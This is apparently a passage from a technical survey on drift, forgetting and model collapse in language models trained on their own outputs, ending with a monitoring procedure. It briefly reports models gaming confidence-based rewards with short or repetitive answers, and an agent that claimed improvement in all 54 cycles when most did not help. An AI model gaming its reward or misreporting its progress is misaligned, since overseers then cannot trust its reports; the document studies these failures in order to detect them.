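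Training on a model's own samples tends to keep this distance small. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the base model gives A 30% of the time, B 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. If the model learns from its own correct answers, it will give A 75% of the time and B 25%, and its KL divergence from the base model will be $\ln 2.5$, or 0.92 nats. If it instead learns from a demonstrator who always writes B, it will also always be correct, but the divergence will be $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. The paper proves that keeping only correct samples gives the smallest possible divergence in this direction among policies that are always correct.

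Two other tests support distance as the explanation. In the digit experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the base model's caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the chemistry task, methods that trained on the model's own samples forgot less than methods that used outside answers, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, agree that a model's own samples are what protects it. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, and measured the change on other tasks. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Countdown gave these results, in percentage points:

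| Method | Gain on Countdown | Average loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| REINFORCE | 7.5 | −0.8 |
| GRPO | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss is a slight improvement. GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, but removing it made little difference, except when Llama models trained on instruction following. The protection therefore came mostly from the data.

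But Chen and colleagues found a much weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52, so a linear fit accounts for about 27% of the variation. A small Qwen model trained on general-knowledge questions diverged by 9.2 and lost 11.9 points when it learned from another model's answers. When it learned from its own initial answers, it diverged by only 3.0 but lost 14.0 points. The divergence estimates used only 100 examples, so some of the mismatch may be noise.

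Another of their results is harder to reconcile with *RL's Razor*. They had each model write five answers per question before training, kept the correct ones, and trained on those for two passes. By the proof above, this data comes from the always-correct policy closest to the base model. Yet a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that learned general knowledge this way ended up far from the base, with a divergence of 39 compared with 4 under GRPO, and lost 35 points on other tasks. Perhaps it learned to copy a few stored answers too closely.

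Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting, and the model did as well on the new task as with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Like DAgger, this method updates the training data as the learner changes. The samples therefore don't always have to come from the latest version of the model, but samples from the initial model alone weren't enough.

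These experiments changed several things at once, because supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ in who writes the text, what the loss rewards and how much information each token provides. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, separated some of these factors using distillation, in which a small student model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a larger teacher. In off-policy distillation the teacher writes the text, while in on-policy distillation the student writes it and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token.

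They trained 1-billion-parameter Llama students on medical questions, science questions and Countdown, and independently varied the writer, the learning rate and the direction of the KL divergence. This divergence measures how closely the student matches its teacher, whereas the one in *RL's Razor* measures how far a model has moved from its starting point.

The learning rate had by far the largest effect on forgetting. At a rate of $10^{-5}$, average performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points, whether the student or the teacher wrote the text. At $5\times10^{-5}$, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. The best accuracy on the new tasks was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's.

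The direction of the divergence mattered more for accuracy. Students that minimised forward KL, the divergence of the teacher from the student, reached 71% to 73% in every setting, while those that minimised reverse KL, the divergence of the student from the teacher, reached between 35% and 72%. Suppose the teacher gives each of two possible tokens a probability of 0.5, but the student gives one of them 0.001. The gradient on that token's score has size 0.499 with forward KL but only 0.007 with reverse KL, because reverse KL multiplies the gradient by the student's own probability for the token. With reverse KL, the student therefore learns very slowly to use a token it has almost ruled out. This helps to explain why reverse KL worked better on text the student had written, where such tokens are less common.

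Students trained with on-policy text still did better on harder versions of Countdown under either direction of KL, but this advantage didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

Piskorz and colleagues show that a model can learn from someone else's text without forgetting much, but they don't show that the learning rate explains the earlier results. Chen and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Llama lost 36 points at a rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, half the lower rate in the distillation study. Their smaller models forgot less at a lower rate, but learned the new task less well even with more training. Distillation may avoid this tradeoff because the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning uses only the one token that somebody wrote. The teachers also came from the same model families as the students, so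 their text was probably closer to what the students would write than most outside data is.

A single figure for distance can also hide where a model has changed. In a small study from May 2026, Nie measured the same drift, 0.0109, in two cases, although retention of earlier abilities was 0.83 in one and 0.95 in the other. The average is the same whether a model moved by 0.0109 nats on each of 100 prompts or by 1.09 nats on one prompt and not at all on the rest. It also doesn't directly measure change on prompts outside the new task, where forgetting happens. A rising divergence is therefore a good reason to test old abilities, but the tests are still needed when divergence is low.

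## Detecting drift when a model learns from its own outputs

A model that keeps training on its own outputs can drift far from its base model through small updates alone. Comparing it with a fixed reference, such as the base model, reveals this drift, but deciding what to do about it requires some idea of the cause. The two main causes are random sampling errors that accumulate from round to round and a biased judge that keeps selecting the same kind of output.

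### Small steps and long distances

Suppose a model outputs a number from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and each update moves the mean by 0.2. The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the squared distance between their means, so each update moves the model by 0.02 nats. With 100 samples each from the model before and after an update, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.14, so a shift of 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

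After 50 updates in the same direction, the mean has moved by 10 and the model is 50 nats from its starting point. If the outputs instead have many dimensions and each update goes in a random direction, the expected squared distance is $50\times0.2^2=2$, so the model ends up only about 1 nat from the start. In both cases, each version is 0.02 nats from the one before it.

Comparing each version of the model with a frozen copy of the first shows how far it has drifted, and the way the divergence grows gives a clue to the cause. When the updates all point the same way, the divergence grows with the square of their number, from 12.5 nats after 25 updates to 50 after 50. When they point in random directions, it only doubles over the same interval, from 0.5 to 1. Steady movement in one direction may be useful learning, so a large divergence doesn't by itself mean that something has gone wrong.

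### How resampling loses rare outputs

Random errors can do harm even if nobody prefers one output to another. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) illustrate this with a fair die. Suppose we roll it ten times and make a new die whose probabilities match the results. Any given face has a $(5/6)^{10}$, or 16%, chance of not coming up, in which case the new die never produces it. If we keep making each new die from ten rolls of the last one, the chance that two rolls of the same die differ starts at 83% and shrinks by a tenth per generation on average. After 20 generations it is about 10%, and eventually only one face is left.

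*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) applies the same reasoning to text. A word with frequency $p$ is missing from a sample of $M$ tokens with probability $(1-p)^M$, so a word that makes up one token in a million has a 37% chance of not appearing in a million-token sample. A word's expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next, but random errors accumulate. If each generation learns only from the previous one's text, a word whose frequency reaches zero can't come back.

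A normal distribution loses its extremes in a similar way. If we repeatedly fit one to $n$ of its own samples by maximum likelihood, the expected variance is multiplied by $1-1/n$ each generation. With $n=100$, it falls to 37% of its original value after 100 generations. The usual correction for small samples keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still approaches zero with probability 1. The average stays constant only because a few runs have very large variances.

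A model that learns from its own outputs can undergo model collapse. Early on, it loses information about rare events, and later its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data. The main cause is training on finite samples, but a model that is too simple to represent the data, or a training method that doesn't find the best fit, can add errors.

Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of passages from those articles, and fine-tuned the next generation of the model on the continuations. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, was 34 after training on the real articles, and training on generated text added 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the models got only slightly worse.

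The generated text came from beam search, which searches for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so the experiment probably combined random errors with a systematic bias toward common text.

### How real data prevent collapse

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that most earlier studies threw away the old data in every round, which isn't how people usually build training sets. The team trained series of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose from round to round when each model's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

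They explained the difference with a linear model. Let $E_1$ be the error after the first round. If each round's data replace the last, the error after $n$ rounds is $nE_1$. If the data accumulate, it is

$$E_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}<\frac{\pi^2}{6}E_1\approx1.64\,E_1.$$

When each round's data are added to the pool, data from round $i$ make up $1/i$ of it on arrival, so their noise adds only $1/i^2$ as much squared error as the first round's. After 20 rounds, the squared error is 1.6 times its first-round value if data accumulate and 20 times if each round's data replace the previous round's.

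The larger pool doesn't prevent degradation by itself. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained each model on a dataset that matched the growing pool in size but was written entirely by the previous model, the language models still got worse, though more slowly. In the linear model, the error after 20 rounds would be 3.6 times the first-round error and would keep growing without limit.

"Real" data here means data from outside the loop. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the children's stories, but this data still protected the smaller models because it stayed fixed. Image models called variational autoencoders were only partly protected. Their error still rose slowly when the data accumulated, and the faces they generated lost details such as glasses.

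Keeping old data prevents new errors from accumulating, but it also makes existing errors slow to correct. Hardt calculated how slow this is for language models. Let $P^*$ be the right distribution of the next token in some context, and $P_t$ the model's distribution after $t$ rounds. If each round's data contain a synthetic share $\lambda$ from the latest model and a fresh share $1-\lambda$ from $P^*$, then with unlimited data

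$$P_t-P^*=\lambda^t\,(P_0-P^*).$$

With 90% synthetic data, the error after 20 rounds is $0.9^{20}$, or 12% of the original. The error still approaches zero if the share of fresh data shrinks over time, provided that the shares add up to infinity. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after $t$ rounds is $1/(t+1)$ of the original. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half of the original.

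If the pool instead keeps everything, and each round adds $r$ units of fresh data and $g$ units of generated data, the error shrinks only in proportion to

$$t^{-r/(r+g)}.$$

If a tenth of each round's additions are fresh and the initial pool is as large as one round's additions, 77% of the original error remains after 20 rounds. Reducing it to 12% would take about two billion rounds. Keeping everything is therefore a good policy if the first dataset was sound, but not if it was badly wrong.

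With $\lambda=1$, Hardt's first formula implies that a model trained only on its own outputs doesn't change, but the formula assumes unlimited data. If we refit a die to infinitely many of its own rolls, its probabilities stay the same because the frequency of each face exactly matches its probability. With ten rolls, the frequencies differ from the probabilities, and the next die is fitted to those frequencies. A model that is stable in an infinite-data analysis can therefore still drift in practice. Mixing in a fixed share of fresh data limits this drift. For example, if each new die is a mixture of 10% fair die and 90% latest rolls, every face keeps a probability of at least 1 in 60.

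*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for generative models in general. It treats repeated training as a random process and shows that the model stays within a bounded region if the ratio of human to synthetic data is above a threshold.

### When someone chooses which outputs to keep

Most self-training loops filter the model's outputs before reusing them. Users pick the picture they like, a program rejects code that fails its tests, or a website promotes popular articles. This selection changes the model even with unlimited data.

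Suppose a model writes in two styles equally often. For each training example, a user sees two outputs and keeps one, choosing the formal style 55% of the time when the styles differ. If $p$ is the share of formal outputs, the next model's share is

$$p+0.1\,p\,(1-p).$$

Selection raises the favored outputs' share from 50% to 52.5% in the first round, and the share passes 99% after about 45 rounds. More training data reduces random drift without weakening selection. With 1,000 examples, the random error in the first round is about 1.6 percentage points. With 100,000 examples, it shrinks to 0.16 points, but selection still adds 2.5 points.

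Outside data also limit the effect of selection. If a tenth of each round's data come from a fixed collection that is half formal, the formal share settles at about 69%.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers users whose tastes also move towards whatever the model produces. If the model trains only on outputs that users have chosen, an output with a large enough early lead eventually becomes the only one the model produces, and users come to prefer it. Which output this is depends on which one had the early lead. The paper also proves that, with enough reference data, the model and its users reach the same final state from any starting point.

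That guarantee is very conservative. When a reward advantage of 1 makes an output about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, the bound allows one round of selection to magnify a difference between two models by a factor of up to 139. The proof would then require chosen outputs to make up less than about 0.7% of the training data. In the simpler example with fixed tastes, the model still settled when they made up 90%.

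Selection can also help. If users choose carefully among a single model's outputs, training on the chosen ones gradually brings the model to match their preferences. But Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, found that this can fail when two models learn from each other. Suppose one model writes captions for images and another draws images from captions. Choosing better captions also changes the training data for the image model, whose pictures later become training data for the caption model. This feedback can weaken the original improvement or even reverse it.

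In larger networks, such effects can travel through a chain of models and return to the first. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives a condition under which small disturbances die out. The condition fails if any closed chain of models amplifies them on average.

The criteria for filtering text also affect how much of its structure survives. Riis compares publishing everything the models write with publishing only text that meets a standard of quality, correctness or novelty. Publishing everything removes any patterns that a model with a short memory can't reproduce. Filtering can preserve such patterns if text needs them to meet the standard. But a filter that keeps only finished proofs removes the failed attempts from which a later model could learn how to search for a proof.

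### Drift without any training

Druck and Smith, of the marketing company Graphite, found a similar loop in systems whose weights never change. Many AI systems search the web and base their answers on the pages they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Druck and Smith had a model answer a question, expanded its answer into an article, and added the article to the sources for the next round.

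Researchers asked GPT-5.2 ten times for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, and its answers differed. They then replaced one of the original sources with an article by the model in each round. After five rounds, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. One streamer who had appeared in five of the original answers now appeared in all ten.

Of 1,528 simulations with three families of models, 79.6% ended with the model giving essentially the same answer every time. In one experiment, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases rose from 22% to 89%. The answers did not collapse in control runs without articles written by the model.

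Both random errors and selection seem to contribute to drift. When Druck and Smith ran the Twitch question nine times, different streamers survived each time, as one would expect from chance. But the models also cited their own articles more often than other sources of similar quality. The simulations leave out new articles by people, so they probably exaggerate how fast drift would happen on the real web.

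Here the model behaves as before in any given state, but it now encounters different states. Comparing its weights with a frozen copy would therefore show no change, and neither would testing it with fixed prompts and sources.

### Models that reward their own majority answer

A model can also grade its own answers during reinforcement learning. In the most common version, an answer earns a reward if it matches the majority of the model's answers to the same problem, much as R-Zero's solver learned from its own votes.

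*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) explains why training a model on its own majority answers can work for a while. Each round makes the majority answer more likely, whether or not it is right. If that answer starts at 40% and each round doubles its odds, it exceeds 99% after eight rounds. This helps on problems where the correct answer is already the most common one, and it entrenches the mistake on the others.

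A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority-vote rewards did as well as rewards based on the true answers, or better. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Tuning the settings delayed the decline, but even with the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

They also tried rewards based on the model's confidence, which failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. In a separate test, they trained on 25 problems one at a time with an entropy-based reward. The model's top answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them, so training mostly strengthened the model's existing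 preferences.

Surprisingly, training stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. In one run with 32 problems, the majority answers to nearly all of them were wrong, yet the model still improved on other mathematics tests.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. Suppose every problem has two possible answers, plus and minus, and the model's preference on problem $i$ is

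$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v.$$

The term $u_i$ is specific to that problem. All problems share the bias $v$, such as a general preference for plus, and $\lambda$ is the strength of this bias. If half of the majority votes are plus and half are minus, their effects on $v$ cancel. But a random batch may contain slightly more plus votes than minus votes. This raises $v$ and makes plus more likely on every problem, which produces more plus votes.

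This growth stops once the model is confident about the individual problems. In Ding's main model, with three answers per vote, a shared bias grows if each problem's preferred answer has a probability below about 79%, and shrinks above that. Each problem gets only $1/N$ of the training, so the model takes longer to become confident when there are more problems. Training on every problem affects the shared bias, so its growth rate doesn't depend on $N$. With enough problems, the bias overwhelms the individual preferences before the model becomes confident, and the model then gives the same answer to everything.

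If the preferred answers start at 62% and $\lambda$ is 0.1, Ding's formula gives a critical number of about 500 problems. Halving $\lambda$ raises it to about 2,000. Larger batches help only a little, because they reduce the initial random imbalance but not the growth that follows.

Ding tested this by training a small Transformer. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory ranked individual runs by risk, but its yes-or-no predictions were right no more often than always predicting a collapse. Rewarding variety in the answers across a batch stopped the model from giving everything the same answer, but another shared bias then grew and accuracy still suffered.

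Individual wrong votes may therefore matter less than whether they all push the model in the same direction. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) uses a similar criterion to explain when majority votes can replace verified answers. The criterion is whether the errors in the votes share a component across the batch. If they don't, their effects on the model can largely cancel.

### When falling entropy is a warning

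Ordinary reinforcement learning can also narrow the range of approaches a model tries, even with a reliable judge. A model that tries fewer alternatives discovers fewer other ways to earn a reward, which narrows the range further. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, by which time it had stopped exploring.

Entropy normally falls somewhat during learning, because a model's answers vary less as they become more accurate. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, therefore raises an alarm only if entropy keeps falling after the reward has stopped rising. Its system then returns to the last checkpoint before the collapse and resumes training with a lower learning rate and a larger entropy bonus.

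Keeping such a bonus fixed is often not enough, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Researchers also disagree about what causes the loss. Some blame the clipping rule in PPO, whereas *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) attributes it to random variation that accumulates over a long run and degrades the distribution the model is learning to match.

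Entropy can also stay level while behaviour changes completely, as it did for the agent at the fork.

### Telling random drift from a biased judge

Taking more samples reduces random error but not bias. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The wrong answer wins 73% of the time with nine votes and 98% of the time with 101, because a larger vote identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, even when that answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates random error from bias and uses the reliability of each vote to set how much the model learns from it.

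Another test is to repeat a run from the same checkpoint with different random seeds. If all the copies move the same way, the cause is probably systematic. If they move in different ways, chance has played a part, but a biased judge may still have amplified it. In Ding's model, for example, chance favors either plus or minus, and the self-assigned reward amplifies that difference until one takes over.

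A control run can help separate drift caused by the judge's choices from drift with other causes. The control is a second copy of the model, trained on the same number of outputs, picked at random instead of by the judge. Drift that also occurs in the control doesn't depend on the judge's choices. If that drift shrinks with a larger sample, it is mostly random, and if it doesn't, the sampling or training method may be biased. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is to assign the same rewards to randomly chosen answers, although this can also change the model's behaviour systematically.

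The most direct test is to compare the judge's decisions with the truth on a small set of problems. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) did this for majority-vote training. The share of correct majority answers fell steadily before the model's performance dropped sharply, so it could have served as an early warning. Excluding the wrong majority answers from training kept performance stable. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns against treating vote accuracy as fixed, because it can fall during training.

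He and colleagues use the same kind of measurement to compare base models, recording the step at which the accuracy of the self-assigned rewards drops below 1%. Across seven models this took 14 to 195 steps, and models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning. They say the test needs no true answers, but measuring the accuracy of the rewards requires them.

A better judge may not help if it can't see the relevant facts. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes an agent with fixed weights that repeatedly tried to improve its work. A simulated group of users, hidden from the agent, measured the real effect. The agent reported an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the cycles had no effect or made things worse.

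Park and Choi then had a strong model judge the changes by reading the full text and its own past decisions. Of the changes it accepted, 44% made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On another task, where the text itself showed whether the agent had succeeded, the same judge did not mistake failures for progress. The study was a small pilot, but it suggests checking what information a judge has before replacing it with a stronger one.

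### A monitoring procedure

The first step is to freeze a set of references before the loop begins. These include the starting model, a few thousand responses sampled from it, and a fixed set of prompts, some of them unrelated to the training task. They also include human-written text and problems with verified answers, both of which must stay out of the training data.

At regular checkpoints, the probability that the current model gives to the saved responses can be used to calculate the KL divergence of the starting model from the current one. This direction is better for finding abandoned behaviour, and it needs no new samples from the starting model. Finding behaviour that the starting model hardly ever produced still requires some new responses from the current model. There is no universal threshold for the divergence. In He and colleagues' experiments, it was 0.057 after 600 steps in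 the stable run with 32 problems and only about twice as high in the run with 512 problems, which collapsed.

The next step is to measure the current model's loss on the human text, both overall and separately for rare words and topics. If a group of words makes up 0.1% of the text and the model's probability for each of them falls by a factor of 100, the average loss over the whole text rises by only 0.005 nats, while the average loss on those words rises by 4.6 nats.

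It also helps to periodically collect new human text and score both the current model and the starting model on it. If both do worse than on the older text, the world has probably changed. If only the current model does worse, training is the more likely cause.

Measuring diversity requires comparing the model's responses to the same prompt, in both method and final answer, and comparing its answers across different prompts. As a model learns to solve a set of problems, its answers to each one may vary less, but it should still give different answers to problems with different solutions.

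Developers should record the model's success rate on the verified problems with one attempt and with a fixed large number of attempts, such as 256. The rate with many attempts indicates whether the model's empirical support is shrinking. Developers should also check the reasoning in a sample of the successful solutions, and compare the reward that the training system assigns with the verified success rate.

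| Alarm | Likely meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The model is far from the start, but each update was small | Many small changes have added up, perhaps including useful learning | Test old abilities and check how fast the distance is growing |
| Loss on rare human text rises | The model is losing uncommon material | Add outside data or larger samples |
| Success with one attempt rises, but success with many falls | The model is relying on fewer methods | Supply the first step of a lost solution to see if the model can still finish it |
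| Entropy falls and reward stops rising | The model has probably stopped exploring too early | Return to an earlier checkpoint and encourage more variety |
| Different prompts get the same answer | A shared bias is taking over | Stop using self-assigned rewards |
| Self-assigned reward rises, but verified success falls | The judge is rewarding mistakes | Use a judge with access to the true outcome |
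| Responses become much shorter or more repetitive | The model may be exploiting the reward formula | Read samples and change the reward |
| Answers in real use become alike, but fixed tests don't change | The model's sources have changed | Find out who or what wrote them |

Thresholds should reflect how much each measurement varies by chance. Measuring the starting model many times with different random seeds is one way to estimate this variation. If a monitor runs five tests at each of 20 checkpoints, and each of the 100 tests independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%. Repeating a test with new samples before acting on an alarm removes most false alarms.
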